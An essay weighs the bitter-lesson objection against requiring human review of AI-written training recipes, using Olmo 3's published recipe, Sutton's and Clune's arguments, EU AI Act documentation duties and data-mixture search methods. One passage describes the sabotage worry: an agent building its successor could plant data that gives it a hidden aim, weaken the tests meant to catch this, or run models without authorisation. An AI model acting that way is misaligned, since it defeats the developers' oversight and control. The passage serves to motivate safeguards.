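# The bitter-lesson objection to human-designed AI training recipes

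## Training recipes and the demand that people can review them

A training recipe is everything that determines how a developer trains an AI model: the data and their proportions, the objective, the optimizer, the settings, the schedule and the code. People have written these recipes for decades, and AI research agents, which propose, code, run and revise training experiments, have now begun to write them too. Some safety proposals would let an AI system help build its successor only if people can review the recipe before training starts. The bitter-lesson objection to these proposals is named after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. It holds that learning and search produce better recipes than people who structure them by hand, so a review requirement would give up the gains from AI-driven research.

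A real case best shows how much there is to review and how much of it people currently decide. Most leading developers keep their recipes secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does not. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data, code, intermediate snapshots and training logs for a family of language models in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts.) The largest companies sell much larger models, and their recipes surely differ in detail, but the list of things to decide is probably much the same.

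### From raw text to finished weights

A language model predicts text by taking in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigning a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is large when the model was confident in a wrong token and close to zero when it was confident in the right one. A procedure called the optimizer makes small changes to the model's weights to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The objective, which here is to minimise this loss, is itself a choice in the recipe, though nearly every developer makes the same choice for the first stage of training.

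To choose the training text, the Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used simple rules to remove pages that came from blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long, were full of symbols, or contained repetitive text, and a language detector to remove pages that weren't in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced the number to 9.7 billion. Most of these rules are hand-structured, meaning people chose them from their understanding of the problem. Anybody can read the rule about symbols and see what it removes and why. The thresholds are more arbitrary. For example, the team deleted extra copies of any passage of 500 bytes or more, and a reader may well wonder why the cutoff wasn't 400.

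The team used a different kind of tool to sort the surviving pages by quality, a small classifier trained on examples of good and bad text. The good examples were instruction data, plain-language explanations from an online forum and chatbot conversations, and the bad examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text. The classifier gave every page a score, and a second classifier assigned the page to one of 24 topics. With twenty quality tiers per topic, the web data fell into 480 bins. The quality classifier is a learned component, a part of the recipe that is itself a trained model. Reviewers can inspect its training examples and read pages from the top and bottom tiers, but nobody wrote down a definition of quality, and the rule for scoring a page is stored in the classifier's weights.

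The next part of the recipe is the data mixture, the share of the training data that comes from each source or topic. Olmo 3's first stage used a mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens: 76.1 per cent web pages, 13.6 per cent academic PDFs, 6.9 per cent program code, 2.6 per cent mathematical web pages, and a small remainder of scientific papers and encyclopedia text. These proportions are quite different from those of the raw pools, because the mixture includes the code about three times and the mathematical pages more than four times, and leaves out about two-thirds of the surviving web pages.

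The team chose most of those numbers by search, trying many candidates and keeping what scored best on a stated measure. Testing each mixture at full size would take a full training run, so the team used proxy models, which are small models trained with little compute to predict how a recipe will do at full size. Each proxy had 30 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the larger Olmo 3, and trained on its own randomly drawn mixture. The team trained roughly five proxies for every source or topic.

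Comparing the proxies called for a measure that works on very weak models. The usual yardstick is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, but models this small often do no better than chance at mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions. Ettinger and colleagues therefore used bits per byte, which is how badly a model predicts a piece of unseen text, per byte of that text. Here the text is the correct answer to a test question:

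bits per byte = −log₂(probability that the model gives to the correct answer) ÷ (length of the answer in bytes)

Lower bits per byte is better. If a model gives a four-byte answer a probability of 1 in 256, the score is 8 bits over 4 bytes, or 2 bits per byte. At a probability of 1 in 16, it falls to 1 bit per byte. The score can change long before the model can produce the answer, so it is useful at small scale. For each test, the team fitted a formula that predicts bits per byte from the mixture, then chose the mixture with the lowest predicted average.

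People limited this search, though. They ruled out repeating any source more than about four to seven times. For programming languages, they fixed code at a quarter of the mixture and let the search vary only the languages within that quarter. They also chose the tests, and the same procedure returned a different mixture when the tests leaned towards mathematics or coding. The choice of tests therefore reflected a good deal of human judgment about what the model is for.

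Hyperparameters are settings that a developer fixes before training, unlike the weights, which are learned during training. The best known is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. In the 32-billion-parameter run, it rose to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 steps and then declined along a smooth curve. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate peaked at half that. Ettinger and colleagues call the higher rate for the larger model unintuitive, but say its larger batch (8 million tokens per step against 4 million) partly compensates. Parts of the schedule look improvised. The team planned the smaller model's curve for 5 trillion tokens and then stretched its second half to reach 5.93 trillion, while the larger run stopped at 5.5 trillion, slightly before the learning rate reached its planned minimum. The team kept most other settings largely unchanged from Olmo 2, the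 previous model. People chose all of these settings and anyone can read them, but it is unclear whether anyone could explain why the peak rate was 0.0006 rather than 0.0005.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a later 7-billion-parameter model trained with almost the same settings as Olmo 3 but with a different architecture, the layout of the network. It reached the same loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, and the same accuracy on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer. Architecture is arguably a choice about the network more than about its training, but the figures suggest how much a developer could gain from one better design decision, and how much it would lose under a rule that blocked that decision.

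After the main run, Olmo 3 went through shorter training stages. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens of denser material, much of which other AI models had written or rewritten. To test a candidate dataset, the team did a short run, typically on 10 billion tokens, half from the candidate and half ordinary web text, and usually compared the result with a run on web text alone. For mathematics, it considered 25 sources over 80 such runs and kept five. Some of the chosen data was derived from the practice problems for MATH, a benchmark the team then used to measure the gain. A reviewer might reasonably ask how much of a 13-point rise there reflects better mathematics and how much reflects familiarity with the style of question. To guard against fooling itself, the team set aside four benchmarks and did not run Olmo 3 on them until release. Another short stage trained the model to handle long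 documents.

Post-training turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions, and the training objective changes from stage to stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward when they pass a check, such as having the right result in mathematics. Each stage also brings new data and new settings. For the fine-tuning stage, the team ran four candidate learning rates side by side, each on 256 graphics processors for 36 hours. The team said it worked this way across post-training because the theory is less developed, so the settings have to be found by experiment.

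Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. They had developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it quickly to the large one. In a run like this, most of the recipe exists before most of the money for the large run is spent.

### What reviewers would have to be able to do

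Developers already test finished models. The demand for review is that when AI systems write the training recipe for their successor, people should also check the recipe before the run starts.

A recipe is readable if a competent person can follow what each step does. It is reviewable if a person can also check the stated reasons for those steps before training starts. Almost all of Olmo 3's recipe is readable, except for the inner workings of its classifiers, but only parts of it are reviewable. A reviewer could test the claim that duplicate pages waste training, but could do much less to check a setting justified mainly by its use in the previous model. Even good human teams do not fully meet the standard of reviewability, so AI agents would not be alone if they fell short of it.

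The demand that people can review training recipes grew out of a red line proposed in March 2024, when an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, met in Beijing. They called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself or another AI system unless people expressly approved the step and helped carry it out. It remained unclear what would make the approval meaningful, since a person can approve a recipe just by clicking a button.

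In 2025 a panel of experts from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking proposed four minimum safeguards to fill that gap. The panel met at a workshop of the Safe AI Forum, which runs international dialogues on AI safety. The panel's first recommendation is that once AI agents automate most of a developer's internal research and engineering, the developer should still thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains its systems, tests them and assures itself that they are safe. This applies however capable or harmless the resulting model may be. The panel set a separate threshold for rapid self-improvement but declined to propose a specific metric for it, because nobody can yet forecast such improvement with much confidence.

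Sabotage is the main worry behind the first threshold. An agent that writes the training code for its successor could slip in data that gives the new model a hidden aim, or weaken the tests meant to expose one. The panel also feared that agents might run models inside the company without authorisation. Testing the finished model is a weaker defence than usual here, because the agents may also have built the tests.

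The recommendation asks developers to understand the facts of training as well as know them. A developer that stores all its code and documents knows that 13.6 per cent of the tokens came from PDFs, in the sense that it has the figure on file. To understand the figure, it would have to be able to say what that share does for the model, and notice if the figure were wrong. This difference hardly matters when the people who chose the figure work nearby, but it matters much more if an agent chose it overnight after ten thousand trials.

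The phrase "safety-critical" limits the duty to part of the recipe, and which parts it covers is debatable. A rule that filters out pages full of symbols seems harmless enough to leave out. The reward in reinforcement learning is clearly safety-critical, and the classifier that selects a model's training documents probably is too. Combined with the red line on human approval, the recommendation implies a check before the training run, since approval would come too late afterward.

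### The nearest duty in law

The closest legal counterpart is a documentation duty in the European Union's AI Act. In the text that the Council of the EU published, Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to describe the design of the model and of its training process. The description must explain how the provider trains the model, which main design decisions it took, and the reasons and assumptions behind them. It must also state the model's optimisation target and how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned the data. On paper this comes close to a reviewable recipe, because providers must give reasons as well as facts.

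The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, says that providers must draw up this documentation, keep it up to date, and supply it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. All of these bodies must treat it as confidential. Models under a free and open-source licence with public weights are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, so Olmo 3, whose makers published far more than the Annex requires, would probably not have to comply. The obligations have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, though it says it prefers to start with technical dialogue with providers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*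 (2026). The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July law that postponed rules for high-risk systems, did not change Annex XI.

This duty still falls well short of the demand that people can review training recipes. The provider writes the document for a regulator who may ask to see it, and Article 53 doesn't require anyone to read it before training goes ahead. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission's guidelines say the obligations begin when the pre-training run begins. The expected level of detail is also modest. A standard form accompanies the EU's voluntary code of practice, and the copy at IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form GPAI* recommends 20 words for the architecture and calls for a "general description" of the key design specifications and their rationale. The passage on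 rationale doesn't require that a person made the choice or could check the reason for it, so an AI agent could pick a data mixture and write the rationale itself, and the document would still look complete.

The demand for review therefore asks for more than this law does, and a developer would lose the most from it when a recipe works better than anyone can explain. Suppose an AI research agent finds a recipe that trains a better model, but nobody, including the agent, can give reasons for it that a person could check. The developer would have to reject the recipe or settle for a version that people can follow. The forfeited share is the fraction of the gain from unrestricted search that the developer loses in this way. The objection is right if this share is close to one, because review would then give up nearly all the gains that AI-written recipes had to offer, but if the share is small,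 the developer loses little by requiring review.

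## The objection, premise by premise

### What Sutton argued

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation end up far ahead of methods that rely on what people know about a problem. The short essay draws its evidence from the history of four fields and contains no experiments. In chess, the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, after researchers had long tried to avoid search. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from data displaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

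Sutton drew four observations from this history. Researchers often try to build their own knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hinder further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

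Sutton's explanation is the falling cost of computation. During a single project, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better. But over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't.

Sutton also concedes that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other". They conflict in practice because time spent on one takes time from the other, people become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method until it makes poor use of extra computation. The two can still be combined, as they were in Deep Blue, the 1997 chess machine. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote a set of notes on the essay, points out that Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second but judged them by roughly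 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. AlphaZero, a later program, taught itself chess from the rules alone and became stronger than any human. Nielsen guesses that if somebody had tried AlphaZero's approach in 1997, Deep Blue would have trounced it.

Nielsen's main complaint is that Sutton says "ultimately" without giving a date. Even if the lesson is true, we can't use it to predict whether knowledge, computation or a mixture will work best over the next five or ten years, so Nielsen treats it as a rule of thumb. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the lesson to argue against a review requirement, because a requirement applies to particular training runs in particular years.

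Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should build in only the general methods that can discover this complexity: "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us." On this view, the complexity belongs in what the system learns, and the method stays simple. A training recipe of this kind might be quite short, and people might be able to review it even though nobody could read the model it produced. An objection to reviewing recipes therefore needs some argument beyond Sutton's essay.

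### From the agent to its training

Sutton's examples concern knowledge built into a chess program or a speech recogniser, whereas a training recipe determines how such a system learns. Two months after Sutton's essay, Jeff Clune applied the argument to how systems learn in *AI-GAs* (2019). The title is short for "AI-generating algorithms", which are algorithms that learn for themselves how to produce general AI.

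Clune describes a pattern in three stages. Researchers first try to program a whole system by hand. When that proves too hard, they hand-code some components and use machine learning to work out how to use them. Eventually there is enough data and computation for the whole system to be learned, and the learned version often performs better. Computer vision went through all three stages, with full learning taking over from around 2012. Clune expected the pattern to continue, but wrote that "increasingly it will apply to the machinery of machine learning itself". There was already some evidence for this in 2019. Search algorithms had found network architectures that beat the best human designs on two heavily studied image benchmarks. Researchers had always set most hyperparameters by hand, but had begun to use algorithms for that too.

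The programme has three parts: learning the architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the training data or environments automatically. Together these cover most of what a training recipe contains. Clune considered generating data the hardest and least explored part.

An experiment on that part probably best illustrates what worries people about learned recipes. Clune and colleagues trained one network, the teacher, to produce artificial images for a second network, the student, to learn from. They tested the student on real handwritten digits, then worked backwards through its whole training process to adjust the teacher so that the next student would do better. The images did not have to look like digits, and Clune calls them "completely unrecognizable and alien". Yet students that trained on them learned to read real digits four times faster than students that trained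 on real examples. A reviewer could look at every image and learn nothing about why they worked. However, reading digits is a very easy machine learning task, and the result does not establish that anything similar would happen in a large language model.

Clune expected hand-built systems to perform better in the near to middle term, partly because the computation needed for full automation did not yet exist. Clune also thought that building by hand was probably safer, because people who build a system piece by piece understand more of it, and that automation was more likely to produce a very large black box whose values differ from ours. But Clune noted that existing networks are already so hard to understand that the extra obscurity may not matter much.

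### The three premises

Neither Sutton nor Clune was writing about review requirements. The objection needs three premises to get from their history to its conclusion:

1. Searched or learned recipes beat hand-structured ones, and the margin grows with compute.
2. Nobody can make such recipes reviewable without losing performance.
3. The gains from AI-driven research lie mainly in the part of the recipe that nobody can make reviewable.

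If all three hold, a review requirement gives up most of what AI-driven research has to offer. Some simple arithmetic shows how they fit together. Take the whole gain that unrestricted search brings over the best hand-structured recipe. Let *u* be the fraction of this gain that comes from parts which are not reviewable as the search left them, and let *l* be the fraction of that portion which disappears when a developer swaps those parts for reviewable ones. Then:

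forfeited share ≈ *u* × *l*

The premise about where the gains lie is a claim about *u*, the fraction of the total gain that comes from unreviewable parts. The premise that review reduces performance is a claim about *l*, the fraction of that portion lost when reviewable substitutes are used. If *u* is 40 per cent and the substitutes keep three-quarters of that portion, the developer loses 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 per cent, of the total gain. Even if both fractions were 70 per cent, the developer would keep about half. (The formula is only approximate, because the parts of a recipe interact.) The objection succeeds in full only if both fractions are close to one. The premise that search outperforms people isn't part of the formula, but it determines how large the total gain is. That matters because even 10 per cent of an enormous gain could decide a race between two companies.

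To test fairly whether search beats people, researchers would give human experts and a search procedure the same total compute, counting every trial, and then compare their recipes on tests that neither had used for tuning. If the search recipes did better, and their lead grew with model size, that would support the premise. If the lead shrank with size, or if an expert's simple formula did equally well, the premise would fail.

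Sutton's history is an imperfect guide to the result of that test. In chess, cheaper computation lets a program search more positions per second, and every game ends in a clear result. Each trial of a training recipe requires a training run, and developers usually want to use cheaper computation for a bigger run rather than more trials. A hundred runs like the larger Olmo 3 model's would cost about $275 million. Small proxy models are far cheaper to train, but the recipe that works best on them may not work best at full size. Clune saw the expense as temporary and compared architecture search to training deep networks in 2010, which was also expensive.

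The goal also has to be measurable. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, a blog essay, points out that Sutton's examples all come from fields where success is easy to quantify. A training recipe can be measured by its loss and benchmark scores, but these are stand-ins for a useful and safe model, and a search will exploit any gap between the two. Extra computation also helps little if a search keeps returning to the same ideas. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) examined AI systems that design other AI agents, a field inspired by Sutton. The resulting designs often behaved much alike, and evolutionary strategies made the problem worse.

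To test whether review reduces performance, researchers could take a searched recipe that works, rewrite it until people can check it, then train again and compare the results. A large loss after several serious attempts would support the premise. The premise would fail if the rewritten recipe kept the gain, or if a search limited to readable recipes found equally good ones. The alien images are evidence for the premise, since it is hard to imagine a rewritten version that a person could follow. But Clune also suggests confining generated environments to a simulator that obeys real physics, which would narrow an enormous search and make the resulting skills easier to understand. So restricting a search to make its results more readable might sometimes help it. "Nobody can" is also a strong claim, and a few failed rewrites would not establish it.

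To find out where the gains come from, researchers need to run an ablation, in which they remove one change at a time from an AI-written recipe and measure how much of the improvement is lost. The results would support the objection if most of the improvement came from learned components and unexplained settings, and would count against it if most came from ordinary code and familiar techniques.

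The evidence so far suggests that AI agents mostly reuse familiar techniques. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compared methods designed by AI agents with human methods on six tasks, mapping both onto a space of possible designs. Only 3.2 per cent of the agents' methods fell outside this space, and in the rest, 95.3 per cent of the component choices had already appeared in a human method. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents improved public training recipes without human help during the search, also by applying known techniques. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says he thinks AI is speeding up research mainly through infrastructure and engineering. He expects models to become superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years, which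 he thinks will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

These findings don't settle the matter. They describe the agents of 2026, and a defender of the objection can reply that stronger agents will find stranger recipes. Counting familiar components also doesn't measure how much each one helps, and one unfamiliar choice could improve results more than fifty familiar ones. People may also understand every technique in a recipe without understanding why the combination works.

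### Who wrote it, how they found it, and what form it takes

The objection gets some of its force from conflating three facts about a recipe: who wrote it, how the author found it, and what form it takes. Real recipes mix these freely, so knowing whether an AI or a human wrote a recipe doesn't tell us whether it came from a vast search or careful thought, or whether it is unreadable or a page of clear instructions.

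Human authorship doesn't guarantee legibility. People built Olmo 3's quality classifier, yet nobody can read its scoring rule. AI authors can also produce legible work. In 2024, Sakana AI, a Japanese company, worked with Oxford and Cambridge on a system in which a language model invented new ways to train language models. The model wrote candidate algorithms for preference tuning, and an evolutionary loop run over many generations yielded one called DiscoPOP. Although a machine wrote DiscoPOP through a search process, an engineer can read the algorithm line by line.

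Sutton's argument that human knowledge loses to computation also depends on authorship, because it assumes that the supply of researchers grows slowly while computation grows exponentially. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked what happens once AI systems do the research, since the number of researchers would then grow as fast as computation. Painstaking, knowledge-based design might then become a sensible use of computing power. Sutton doubted the question's premise and pointed out that AlphaZero had improved on its predecessor by dropping human knowledge. But he also called the bitter lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that it need not hold for the next 70 years. If a million AI researchers wrote recipes by reasoning about each step, it is unclear whether the lesson would favor their work or count against it.

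The method used to find a recipe puts few limits on the recipe's form. A search returns the kind of object its designers chose to search over, such as a network's weights or, for Olmo 3's data mixture, a short list of percentages. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) describes a system in which agents research data sources and processing methods, then draw up a structured menu of compatible options. The search selects from that menu, so the result is a combination of options that people can look up.

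Recent methods have arguably moved towards forms that people can read. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) contrasts research agents with older approaches such as architecture search and learned optimizers, which either work within a space that people define in advance or need every step of the pipeline to be differentiable. An agent can propose any idea it can express in ordinary language and test it by writing and running code. According to *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026), Clune's own line of research has gone the same way, with recent systems that use language models to explore new components by generating code. This is a problem for the objection, because the method with the widest reach also produces readable text. But the text may not give good reasons, and people may not have time to read it all.

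A review requirement restricts a recipe's form and the reasons given for it, but developers can still choose who or what writes it and how to search for it. Most of the evidence that search beats people concerns the search method, so it could be sound without showing that review has any drawbacks.

### Four grades of reviewability

"Reviewable" can mean several things, and the objection is much more plausible on some meanings than on others. It helps to ask which of four things a reviewer can do with a given part of a recipe:

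1. Inspect it. The reviewer can see the code, data, settings and weights.
2. Follow it, as with any readable recipe.
3. Check the stated reasons for it before training starts, as with a reviewable recipe.
4. Predict the trained model from it. The reviewer can tell in advance what the finished model will do.

The hardest question is what counts as a reason. If "it scored best" is enough, every recipe found by search has a reason and the objection fails. But a sabotaged recipe might also score best, so a score alone gives a reviewer little protection. A useful reason includes a further claim that could turn out to be false. For example, the formula behind Olmo 3's data mixture predicts scores for mixtures that nobody has tried, and a reviewer can check those predictions by training a few more small models.

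The table sorts some awkward cases.

| Part of a recipe | Who or what chose it | How | Form | What a reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learning rate copied from an earlier model | People | Imitation | A number | Inspect and follow |
| A one-line update rule from blind search | A search program | Random changes, keeping the best scorer | A formula | Inspect and follow; check reasons if someone works them out later |
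| Olmo 3's data mixture | People and a fitted formula | Search with proxy models | A list of percentages | Inspect, follow and check reasons; predict some scores |
| DiscoPOP | A language model | Evolutionary loop | A written algorithm | Inspect and follow; check any reasons that come with it |
| Olmo 3's quality classifier | People chose the examples; training set the weights | Learning | Weights | Inspect, and sample the pages it prefers |
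| Clune's artificial images | A teacher network | Learning | Unrecognisable images | Inspect |

The copied learning rate counts against the view that human recipes are reviewable by default. Someone picked a value that worked, and other teams copied it without knowing why it was chosen over others. Clune's remark that people found most hyperparameters by hand suggests that such settings are common. However, a team can test the copied value with fairly little compute by training small models at half and at double that value. If the loss barely changes, the team has a checkable reason for leaving the setting alone.

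People may also be able to review a formula found by blind search, even though no understanding went into the search. A program could make random changes to the rule for updating a network's weights, train a small model with each version, and keep whichever scores best. After a million trials, it returns a single line of algebra. Anyone with the right training can follow that formula, and mathematicians can try to explain why it works. If they suggest that it works because it ignores the size of unusually large errors, they can test that by using the rule on data with and without such errors. The person who explains a step need not be the one who found it. The premise that nobody can make searched recipes reviewable therefore depends on how often people find such explanations and how long it takes them.

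The artificial images are the hard case because a reviewer can open every file but can't explain what any image contributes. The reviewer knows only that student models trained on the images do well. If the best future recipes looked like this, the objection would be strong.

Nobody can fully predict a trained model from its recipe, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Developers can use small models to forecast some scores, sometimes without understanding the recipe's components, so a reviewer can make partial predictions without being able to follow the recipe. But developers can't forecast a new model's behavior in any detail, so requiring full prediction would stop all training of advanced models, including training that people design. The demand for review that grew out of the Beijing red line is closer to a demand for checkable reasons. The objection is least convincing against a demand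 only that people be able to follow a recipe, and the impossibility of full prediction doesn't make it more convincing there.

### The human knowledge loophole

Large language models are an awkward fit for the bitter lesson because they learn from text that people wrote. Still, they are the most famous product of scaling, and people often cite them as proof of the lesson.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised an early form of this problem in *A Better Lesson*, a week after Sutton's essay appeared. He argued that human effort had only moved into the training sets, the labels, the network design and the "training regime", and that leaving it out was sleight of hand. One of his examples is an image network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, whatever the light. A developer could program that knowledge in directly or collect and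 label a vast number of images until the network learned it, and Brooks counts both as building knowledge in.

*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an essay on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, applies the argument to language models. Sutton's warning covers the knowledge of the researchers who build a system but not the human knowledge in its training data, which is the loophole. The loophole is easy to miss in chess and Go, where a program can generate unlimited games by playing itself. Language models train on text that someone had to write, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. The essay argues that using text from other language models doesn't remove this dependence on people, since those models learned from people too. It also points to developers who select training text to raise scores on benchmarks they chose in advance. It compares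 this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that developers now use hundreds of examples in place of each rule.

Sutton partly agrees. In the interview with Patel, he said that language models are clearly a way of using massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

A defender of the bitter lesson has two replies. One is that Sutton's essay never objected to human data. It lists "huge training sets" alongside greater computation as part of how deep learning won in speech recognition. The essay warns against researchers coding in their own theories of how thinking works, and a person who transcribes a recording supplies an example of speech without any theory about it. This seems a fair reading of the essay.

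Sutton's own reply is bolder. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would make them another case of human knowledge losing in the end. He still held this view in October 2026, when he put language models at about a quarter of intelligence in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed also called synthetic data "a big mistake". A defender making a weaker claim could point out that language models already learn mathematics by trial and error, with a program checking their answers. Patel made a similar point, and Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning than to learning how the physical world works.

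Either reply weakens the use of Sutton's lesson against review. If Sutton is right that language models are on the losing side of the lesson, their recipes are a poor example of what it recommends, and a developer who wants to train one without review can hardly cite him in support. If the lesson was never aimed at human data, language models do count as a win for learning, but it is still an open question who should choose the data. Deciding how much of the training text should be mathematics is a judgment about the problem, and search has often beaten judgments of that kind. Developers can test whether it does so here by comparing proportions that people chose with proportions that a search found.

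## Searched data mixtures against hand-set ones

Data mixtures are a good test of whether search beats people, because developers have set the proportions both by hand and by search, and several teams have compared the results. The search is also simple enough to follow from start to finish.

### How the search works

*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method the Olmo 3 team used to choose its data mixture and tests the options at each step. The team first divides its text into *m* domains, such as web pages on one topic or files in one programming language. Domain *j* holds *N*ⱼ tokens. A mixture is a list of shares *p* = (*p*₁, …, *p*ₘ) that add up to 1, so a model that trains on *R* tokens sees *p*ⱼ × *R* tokens from domain *j*. The aim is to find the mixture that gives the model the lowest average bits per byte over a chosen set of tests.

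Most published methods follow the same three steps as the Olmo 3 search. The first is to train a set of proxy models, called a swarm, on random mixtures and score each model. The mixtures are sampled around the natural distribution, in which each domain's share of the training data equals its share of the available text.

The second step is a regression, which fits the prediction formulas to these results. *Olmix* uses a separate formula for each test *i*:

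predicted score on test *i* = *c*ᵢ + exp(*A*ᵢ₁*p*₁ + *A*ᵢ₂*p*₂ + … + *A*ᵢₘ*p*ₘ)

No mixture can get below the constant *c*ᵢ. The coefficient *A*ᵢⱼ measures how much domain *j* matters for test *i*, and a negative value means that more text from that domain improves the score. Because of the exponential, each equal addition of useful text improves the score less than the last.

The third step is to find the shares that minimise

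average predicted score + λ × (distance of *p* from the natural distribution)

while keeping every share *p*ⱼ at or below *kN*ⱼ/*R*. This limit stops the model from seeing any domain more than *k* times. The distance is a standard measure called the KL divergence, and λ sets how strongly the formula pulls the answer back towards the natural distribution.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer has 800 billion tokens of web text, 150 billion of code and 50 billion of mathematics. It plans to train on 1,000 billion tokens and to repeat nothing more than four times. It has three tests, trains twelve proxies on random mixtures, and fits these formulas:

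general knowledge = 0.5 + exp(−2 × web share)

coding = 0.5 + exp(−1 × code share)

mathematics = 0.5 + exp(−4 × mathematics share)

A real fit would give every domain a coefficient in every formula, because code, for instance, might help with mathematics. The example sets these cross-domain coefficients and λ to zero to keep the arithmetic short.

| Mixture (invented) | Web | Code | Mathematics | Passes over the mathematics text | Predicted average |
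|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1 | 1.13 |
| Best with no limit on repeats | 43% | 18% | 39% | about 8 | 0.99 |
| Best with a limit of four | 50% | 30% | 20% | 4 | 1.02 |

With no limit, the best predicted mixture goes through the small mathematics collection about eight times. The formula doesn't account for the harm from repetition, so it probably overestimates how well this mixture would perform. The limit caps mathematics at 20 per cent, and most of the freed share goes to code.

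### Making the search reliable

Before *Olmix*, published methods differed in nearly every setting, often without stated reasons. Their proxies ranged from 1 million to about 400 million parameters, and their swarms from about 20 models to more than 500.

To find out how small a proxy can be, Chen and colleagues trained proxies and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical. The correlation was about 0.89 for proxies with 15 million parameters or more, but only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million, which the team considered too unreliable to guide decisions. The team used proxies with 30 million parameters, each trained on 3 billion tokens, for most of its work.

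The number of proxies a search needs grows in proportion to the number of domains, whereas some earlier work had assumed it grew with the square. The team recommends at least 3(*m* + 1) proxies for *m* domains, which is 75 for 24 domains and 195 for 64. This makes it practical to divide the data quite finely.

The mixture with the best predicted score produced a worse 1-billion-parameter model than a mixture pulled part of the way back towards the natural distribution, because the formulas fit imperfectly and results from small models only roughly predict results from large ones. The final model's score also depended on where the search started. When the team scattered its random mixtures around a weak guess, the model scored 0.797 bits per byte (lower is better), compared with 0.765 when it scattered them around the natural distribution.

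Developers also keep changing their datasets, and each change can make the old mixture out of date. Chen and colleagues simulated a project with five such changes, which ended with 64 domains. Repeating the whole search after every change took 832 proxy runs. Another method took only 216, because it keeps the old ratios among the unchanged domains and treats them all as one domain. For example, if three old domains have shares of 25, 25 and 50 per cent, and the new search gives 60 per cent to a new domain, the old ones shrink to 10, 10 and 20 per cent. Parameters multiplied by tokens is a rough measure of compute. By that measure, the 216 runs used about a fifth as much compute as training one 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and about 0.01 per cent as much as the larger Olmo 3's main run.

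The team trained a model of that size on the resulting mixture. It scored 11.6 per cent better in average bits per byte than a model trained on the natural distribution, and repeating the full search raised the gain only to 12.2 per cent. A variant that recomputed a few more of the shares reached 12.0 per cent, and a model trained on its best mixture matched the final score of the natural-distribution model in about a third of the training steps.

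These are large gains over the natural distribution, which is the mixture a developer gets by using all the text it has. That is a common default, so the comparison is useful for deciding whether to run a search at all. It doesn't establish that the search would beat a mixture an expert had chosen carefully.

### Search against human choices

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared an earlier version of the method directly with human choices. They used 17 sources from the Pile, a public collection of text whose creators had set each source's share by hand. They trained 512 proxies on 1 billion tokens each. The proxies nominally had 1 million parameters, but Chen and colleagues later found from the public code that they had closer to 15 million, which may explain why such small proxies worked.

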